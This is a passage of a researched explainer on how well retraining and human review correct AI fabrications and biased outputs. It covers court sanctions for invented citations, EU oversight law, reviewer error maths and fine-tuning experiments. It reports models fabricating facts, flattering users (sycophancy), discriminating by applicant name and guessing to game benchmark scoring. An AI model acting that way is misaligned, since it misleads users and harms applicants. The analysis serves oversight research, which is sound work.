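# How reliably fine-tuning and human review correct fabricated and biased AI outputs

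## The errors, the two corrections, and how success is measured

Large language models and other AI systems now draft legal briefs, rank job applicants and suggest diagnoses. Court rulings and government rules on AI often address two kinds of error in their outputs. A fabrication, or hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A biased output treats people differently by group membership when the task doesn't justify it. Developers and regulators usually try to correct both by retraining the model periodically on real-world data and having a person check its outputs. Studies have to test whether and how often these two corrections work, and the results depend heavily on what each study counts as success.

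### An invented citation and a tilted recommendation

*Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in a New York federal court, is a plain case of fabrication. A defence lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he found cases through an internet search, ran the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations, though he had access to legal research tools through a bar library. Two more of his filings contained false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered default judgment against his client, and in October ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had exposed the problem.

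Courts have dealt with AI fabrications since at least 2023, when the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata v. Avianca* criticized two lawyers and their firm for submitting judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year. *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) put a public database's tally above 2,000 by late October 2026, although *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported that the number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of that year. These counts cover only fabrications that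 reached a judge's written decision, so they are a poor guide to how often models fabricate or how often lawyers catch it first.

As an example of bias, suppose an employer's screening tool reads a CV under the name Thomas and recommends an interview. When someone changes only the name to Julia, the tool recommends rejection, although nothing in the job justifies the difference.

A checker has to look for the two errors in different ways. Anyone can test a single citation by looking it up. But no one can detect the bias from Julia's file alone, because her rejection looks the same whether or not her gender caused it. Detecting it requires the paired CV or statistics over many applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly gives group fairness as an example of something for overseers to monitor across many decisions, over days or weeks, rather than case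 by case.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. At each position in a very large body of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over all the tokens xₜ in the text. This formula doesn't measure truth, so a case name with a plausible volume and page number can be a very likely continuation of a legal argument even if the case doesn't exist.

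Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including refining models for specific tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same formula as the earlier training, but on different text. The model learns to reproduce example answers to example requests, with the answers written by people or another model. If the examples include admissions of ignorance, the model becomes more likely to produce them.

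In preference training, raters compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The developer then commonly fits a reward model, which gives each output a score r so that the probability of a rater preferring output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer trains the language model to produce outputs with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The scores reflect what raters liked, which is often but not always what was true. The two can differ, for example, when a model shows sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

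Reinforcement learning is the general method behind much preference training. The model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches a reference.

In periodic fine-tuning on real-world data, an operator collects material from live use or current records, such as conversation logs, user ratings, reviewers' corrections and new documents. Staff filter and label this material, train a copy of the model on it, and compare the copy with the old version on questions that were not in either version's training data. If the copy does better, they release it. They repeat the process some months later, partly to counter drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes from what its training data describes.

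"Real-world data" can mean a verified set of court decisions, but it can also mean ten years of a company's hiring decisions, which may contain the preference for men that the employer wants to remove, or chat logs full of fabrications that no user noticed. Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, the loss of facts or behaviour the model had before. Fine-tuning changes only the model's weights, so it is a different remedy from software that looks up documents while the model is answering, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does.

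### Who checks, and when

In human review, a person checks a model's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect, as when a recruiter approves each rejection before the letter goes out. In monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. In an audit, someone examines outputs, often only a sample, after they have taken effect.

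The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says oversight may have the greatest effect while a system is operating, because a person can still intervene before harm occurs. Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards is more practical when volumes are high, but the harm may already have happened, and people whose files weren't sampled may never learn of an error.

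The EDPS considers human oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which takes more than having a person present. It lists four conditions, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a way to override the system, the information to judge its decisions, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's public employment service shows how these conditions can fail. Between 2014 and 2019, its advisors could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Heavy workloads, limited training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides kept them from using much of that power.

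Gaube and colleagues also count retraining among the actions an overseer can order, so fine-tuning and human review overlap. A reviewer's corrections can become training data for the next round, and the reviewer's mistakes will be included with them.

Reviewers can trust automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It causes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, as when a recruiter who would have interviewed Julia turns her down because the tool did. It also causes errors of omission, where someone misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Measures that reduce one tendency can increase the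 other. For example, a stern warning about the model's errors may lead reviewers to stop more bad outputs but also to spoil more good ones. People can also detect fewer problems as a monitoring task goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts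 on it, with possible exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Paragraph 4(b) names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since a recruiter can know about automation bias and still defer to the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Polish case supports their point about context, because the workloads and the managers belonged to the agency that used the algorithm.

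The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The amending regulation's recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for change. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, FPF (2026). Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers.

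There is still no settled way for an authority to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right moments takes an experiment or very good records.

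### Counting catches and false corrections

Each output that a reviewer handles falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer leaves it | Reviewer changes or stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Miss | Catch |
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | False correction |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and stops or corrects. A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the rate means little by itself. Studies also need to report false corrections, where the reviewer rejects or changes a correct output. Ideally, they report the errors left after review too, which are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced.

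Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separately measures two things that affect the catch rate: how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and how readily the reviewer objects. Let H be the catch rate and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. The reviewer's ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and changes 20% of right outputs has a d′ of about 1.7. So does one who catches 90% and changes 34%. The second reviewer catches more errors only because they object more readily.

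Agreement rates are easier to collect but much harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred too readily, but the same rate is consistent with perfect review. If the algorithm was wrong in 5% of cases, officers who overrode exactly those cases would have caught every error, while officers who overrode 5% of cases at random would have caught about one error in twenty.

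The natural way to measure the effect of fine-tuning is to test the model before and after the extra training on the same unseen questions. The share of false answers can mislead on its own, because a model that declines every question never fabricates, so a study should also report the share of right answers. To measure bias, researchers can change only the name on a CV and see how much the model's recommendation changes.

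### Why the person-alone group matters

A full test of human review compares a person alone, the model alone, and the two together. Many studies leave one of these out, and the invented figures below show what they can't measure as a result. Reviewers judge 100 cases while seeing a model's suggestion for each, and 80 of the suggestions are right and 20 are wrong. Each entry is the number of cases judged correctly.

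| | Suggestion right (80 cases) | Suggestion wrong (20 cases) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with model | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person alone, scenario A | 68 | 7 | 75 |
| Person alone, scenario B | 68 | 16 | 84 |

A study with only the top two rows would find that reviewers were right 90% of the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Such a study could not show whether automation bias caused that 60-point gap, because the top two rows are identical in both scenarios. In scenario A, the gap arose mainly because the cases the model got wrong were hard for people too. The bad suggestions led to one fewer correct judgement, and the model helped overall. In scenario B, the bad suggestions led to ten fewer correct judgements, and the model made people less accurate overall.

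The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. As described, the experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it shows that the suggestions influenced the radiologists but not how accurate they would have been unaided. The EDPS paper also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Some of the patient descriptions came without a recommendation, which provided the kind of baseline that scenarios A and B require.

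Gaube and colleagues set out three increasingly demanding standards for effective oversight: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects its errors, or person and system together outperform either alone. The model-alone row is needed to test the last standard, called synergy, which neither scenario meets. In scenario A, the model raises the person's score from 75 to 78, but the model alone would have scored 80.

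The same comparison applies to biased outputs, but with the gap between groups measured instead of accuracy or alongside it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. According to the EDPS's summary, some participants saw recommendations, either from a system designed to mitigate bias or from one that was not, and others saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones.

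## What mathematical models say about the limits of both corrections

Some limits on fine-tuning and human review follow from statistics alone. The best-known argument about fabrication comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It argues that pre-training produces fabrications even when the training text contains no errors, and that later training fails to remove them because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, refined the argument and added an experiment. For human review, simple algebra shows that a reviewer can leave more errors than the model made.

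### Why error-free text still leads to fabrication

Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can use it to judge statements by accepting those with high probability and rejecting the rest. If these judgments are often wrong about some kind of fact, the model must also often generate falsehoods about it.

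To make this exact, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Half of the judge's test cases are genuine text and half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge gets a share j of the test cases wrong, then the share of the model's own outputs that are errors is at least

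2j − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements that the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in genuine text. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything. It therefore classifies all the random errors correctly but all the genuine text incorrectly, so j is one half. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual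 error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids the errors the formula predicts because its output no longer resembles the text it learned from, which makes its δ very large. Fine-tuning can avoid errors in the same way, so Kalai and colleagues hold that fabrication is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pre-training.

The theory covers fabrication but not bias, because E contains single statements and Julia's rejection is an error only by comparison with Thomas's result.

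### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the fabrication rate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one not in the sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should fabricate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times.

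The "about" matters. With s for the share of facts that appear once, N for the number of training examples and |E| now for the number of wrong answers to a question, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability an error rate of at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 20% single appearances and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate for birthdays is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship.

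The theorem covers training on one body of text, not later updates, but it suggests a difficulty for periodic fine-tuning. An operator who adds a quarter's local records adds many facts that appear only once, and the model is least reliable on such facts.

The single-appearance rule does not explain invented references well. A published work usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, a CV and other works' reference lists, so few references should appear only once. Yet models often fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store titles compared with a database. The same is probably true of court decisions that later decisions cite. If so, the rule does not explain the false citations in *Flycatcher*, and more training text would not necessarily prevent them.

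### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer rated fair that contained fabrications.

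Two OpenAI models show the effect. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

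p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is above t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint prints 2, a slip). Answering at a confidence of 0.6 then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. At a confidence of 0.8 it scores +0.2 and should answer.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Under ordinary grading, the remedy lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the remedy raised all four scores. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy,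 worse than if they had declined every question.

This experiment changed the prompts but not the models' training. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, but don't measure how much fabrication results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues also name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two empirically.

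### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, continues patterns in text and has no access to the things the text is about. In their view, it therefore can't detect when it lacks grounds for an answer, and no change of incentives or fine-tuning can eliminate fabrication. They say only an outside check can eliminate it, and propose a "Licensing Oracle" that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails.

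OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, responds to such claims by arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. GPT-5-mini, for example, declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov regard abstention as another learned pattern of words, but a learned pattern is good enough if the model produces it on the questions it would probably get wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that this could happen. The error rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell steadily as its confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across groups of answers, and its confidence also predicted when it abstained.

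The objection is stronger against a promise of zero fabrications. To show that zero is possible, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." Such a system is much closer to the Licensing Oracle than to a fine-tuned chatbot.

A model may also have a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and still ignore the stated threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four small open models. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstentions, but the rate changed by only −0.8 percentage points. The four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as t rose, so model size may partly explain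 the failure.

Fine-tuning did not reliably make a model follow a confidence threshold. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. Software outside the model can enforce a threshold t by showing an answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeds t, but the estimate has to be calibrated on similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

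### The errors left after review

Four quantities determine how many errors remain after human review. Let e be the model's error rate, c the catch rate, f the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes, and h the share of those false corrections that do harm. Replacing one sound citation with another is a harmless false correction, whereas deleting the key precedent is a harmful one. Reviewers miss e(1 − c) of all outputs and spoil (1 − e)fh, so the remaining error rate is

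e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fh.

The figures in this table are illustrations, per 1,000 outputs, with f = 4% and h = 50% in both rows.

| | Errors before review | Missed | Added by reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 5%, c = 60% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| e = 1%, c = 40% | 10 | 6 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

In the first row, review removes 30 errors and adds 19. In the second, the better model makes only ten errors and produces slightly more correct outputs that the reviewer could spoil. The reviewer removes four errors and adds about 20. The lower catch rate isn't the main reason review becomes harmful, because even at 60% about 24 errors would remain, compared with ten without review. An operator can therefore make a useful review harmful by improving the model and keeping the review the same. The new model with review still has fewer errors than the old model with review, but it would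 have even fewer without review.

Review reduces errors only when the error rate, e, is above fh/(c + fh). This break-even rate is 3.2% when the catch rate is 60% and 4.8% when it is 40%. At an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 40%, review would reduce errors only if the reviewer changed fewer than about 8 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. In the second row, review is still worthwhile if each error caught would have done more than five times the harm of each error the reviewer adds. The formula also treats every catch as a successful repair, although a reviewer may replace one false date with another. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, but a study has to measure h, and 50% is only a guess.

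### How readily a reviewer should object

Signal detection theory helps explain why rare errors are such a problem. Each output raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when the suspicion passes a cut-off. Wrong outputs raise more suspicion on average, but the bell curves of suspicion for right and wrong outputs overlap. The distance between the centres of the curves is called d′. Better evidence, skill or attention increases d′, whereas lowering the cut-off only makes the reviewer object more readily.

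The reviewer in the table's first row has a d′ of 2.0. To leave the fewest errors, that reviewer should object only when the level of suspicion is at least (1 − e)h/e times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one. This threshold is 9.5 when 5% of outputs are wrong and 49.5 when 1% are. At a threshold of 49.5, the reviewer would catch only 17% of errors and change 0.16% of right outputs, leaving about 9 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 10. A low catch rate on rare errors may therefore reflect the best available policy rather than laziness, but the review still accomplishes very little.

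In the table's second row, the catch rate falls while f stays at 4%, so d′ drops to 1.5. The reviewer has become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, not just more lenient. The experiments on fatigue and rare errors address whether rarity has this effect on real people.

How well review works depends as much on the type of error as on the reviewer. Looking up a citation greatly raises a lawyer's d′, but a recruiter with only Julia's file may have a d′ close to zero. That recruiter would overturn biased and fair rejections at about the same rate, and a warning to be vigilant would increase both equally.

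These calculations assume bell curves of equal width and a reviewer who knows the error rate. The first assumption may be badly wrong for fabrications, since some false citations look absurd and others look perfect. The second is often wrong too, because nobody can know the error rate without checking the outputs.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

How much a second reviewer improves on a catch rate of 60% depends on how often both reviewers miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both, so together they catch 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the total stays at 60%.

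Two reviewers can miss the same errors without any contact between them, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Each catches 60% overall. If they judge independently, both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 49% of the subtle ones, so together they catch 75%.

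The second reviewer also makes false corrections. If either person's objection is enough, as in the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match, two independent reviewers with f = 4% change 7.8% of right outputs. In the first illustration, they would miss only 8 of the 50 errors but add 37, leaving 45, compared with 39 after a single reviewer. If both had to object, they would miss 32 errors and add fewer than one. Which rule is better depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false correction.

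The consistency check in Kalai and colleagues has a model check itself, so it can pass an error that the model makes twice. Their published scores imply that the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models but only a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed between 8% and 27% of each model's right answers.

### Missed errors as training examples

When an operator fine-tunes a model on reviewed outputs, every error a reviewer let pass enters the training set as a correct example. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce that error, just as it would for a true statement. Kalai and colleagues note that language models copy factual errors from their training data, and they expect that when the data contain mistakes, error rates will be higher than their formulas give.

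Selecting training data through review can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, again half obvious and half subtle, and a single reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. The reviewer passes 20 errors, of which 17.5 are subtle. Now assume the next model reproduces the errors in its training set at the same rate, ignoring those the reviewer added. It makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, seven in eight of them subtle. The same reviewer, just as skilled and careful as before, now catches 37.5% of the errors instead of 60%. With the earlier values of f and h, review would raise the total from 20 errors to 32.

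The operator's records would overstate the improvement, because caught errors would fall by 75%, from 30 to 7.5, while actual errors would fall by 60%. The usual safeguard is to compare the new model with the old on unseen questions, but this fails if the same reviewers supplied the answers. If the new model has learned to make errors the reviewers miss, those errors would be marked correct.

The feedback loop could be even stronger for bias. If recruiters who see one file at a time approve nearly every biased rejection, nearly all of those rejections return to the training data as examples of good judgement. How strongly this happens in practice depends on how faithfully a model copies a small share of bad examples, and on whether the operator adds answers from a source other than the reviewers, such as a court database. Algebra can't determine either of these, so observed retraining loops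 are better evidence.

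## Training experiments on fabricated facts

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model fine-tuned on new facts learns them and keeps the ones it already has. Most later experiments build on its design.

### Facts the model did not know

The researchers used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and a large set of short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 others sampled with some randomness. They called a fact highly known if the most likely answer was right with every prompt, maybe known if it was right with only some, weakly known if only the random samples were ever right, and unknown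 if no answer was right. About 36% of the facts were unknown.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. They tested each copy on questions that were not in its training set, so it had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training. If they stopped training when accuracy on a validation set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, but the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen.

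A simple equation fitted the results well, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning known ones raised it. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell, by a smaller amount, on kinds of question that never appeared in training.

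Early stopping is therefore a good safeguard for teaching the model a format or a task, but a poor one for updating its facts, because it works by ending training before the model learns the new facts.

### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat this damage as forgetting and try to prevent it. They fine-tuned several open models, mainly a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They also tracked other highly known facts that they kept out of training.

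In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, and it levelled off once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts alone, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable. This is good evidence that the unknown facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the drop.

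Their simplest remedy is to train only some of the weights. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research links the feed-forward layers to storing facts.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
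| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones. This method suits an operator who wants to change a chatbot's format or tone, but not one who wants to add last quarter's court decisions.

For that second purpose they used self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from its own earlier answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on all 16,000 facts with the loss

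L = L_task + λ L_distill.

L_task is the ordinary loss for reproducing the example answers. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the frozen copy's. It is τ² Σ q log(q/p), averaged over the tokens, where q is the frozen copy's probability for a candidate token, p is the current model's, and the sum runs over all candidates. The temperature τ, here 0.5, controls how strongly both sets of probabilities favour the most likely candidates, and λ, here 1, sets the weight of L_distill.

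With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before (within 1.5 points). Held-out accuracy was 91% with self-distillation and 78% to 84% with several other methods, most of which keep the model's weights close to their earlier values.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest factual accuracy reached by any run, self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it, and attention-only training ended 0.9 points below it. These gaps overstate the harm because accuracy rose early in training. Compared with each run's own starting point, standard fine-tuning lost 2.6 points, while self-distillation gained 3.1 and attention-only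 training gained 4.3. On a test of response quality, self-distillation scored slightly higher than standard fine-tuning, and attention-only training scored slightly lower.

These results are promising for periodic fine-tuning, but they cover only one kind of fabrication. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if it is wrong and the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. The invented cases in *Flycatcher* would not count, since no model could have learned cases that do not exist. The models Kaplan and colleagues tested were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

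### Why similar names interfere

Learning new facts could damage a model's knowledge of old ones in several ways. Training might teach the model to answer whether or not it has grounds to, or the model might run out of capacity to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues favour another explanation, that new facts interfere with old facts about similar things.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, so if limited capacity or a habit of answering were the cause, both should have reduced its accuracy on held-out facts by similar amounts. But with a million new facts, the name-like places reduced that accuracy by 39 points, while the random codes reduced it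 by no more than 4.

The damage also grew with similarity. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 10.3 points for the name-like places and 2.1 for the random codes. Replacing one part of each name with random characters reduced the loss to 7.2 points, and replacing two parts reduced it to 3.8.

A simplified model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose the network represents each place x by a list of numbers kₓ, its key, and uses the key to look up a country. One training step on a new place j changes the score of any candidate country for an old place h by

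η × (a term that depends on the two countries) × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩,

where η is the size of the training step and the last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. The keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap heavily, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code overlaps much less with Milan and does little harm.

This is strong evidence against lack of room as the main cause, but weaker evidence against a habit of answering, because the experiment used only questions about which country a place is in. Gekhman and colleagues also found losses on unrelated kinds of question, which they attribute to the model learning to give answers without grounds. Interference and a habit of answering could both contribute. If interference is the main cause, legal updates are a hard case for fine-tuning, because new case names look much like old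 ones.

### How the damage spreads

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured how widely new knowledge causes factual hallucinations. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught a small Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, so they could control exactly which facts it had seen. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these people.

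When every birth-year question in the training set was about someone new to the model, its accuracy on the birth years of people it already knew fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%, but the death-year questions in the training set still included people the model knew. On real questions drawn from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to 17.9%.

The mix of known and new facts within each kind of fact mattered more than the overall share of new facts. When the training set had some known birth years, the damage grew slowly as Dang and colleagues added unknown ones, but when it had none, even a few unknown birth years did severe damage. A batch of documents about new events could easily resemble the second case, with no known facts of a given kind.

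The damage also depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning questions about new people, then tested it on variants of those questions about people it already knew. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. Training on new facts also reduced the model's attention to the person's name, which is consistent with the model responding more to a question's phrasing than to the person it is about.

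The proposed remedy is to save some known facts for the end of training. With known facts as the last 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same data in random order gave worse results. An operator could do this easily, but the scores measure only how well the model retains old facts, not how many of the new ones it retains.

### Training only on what the model can recall

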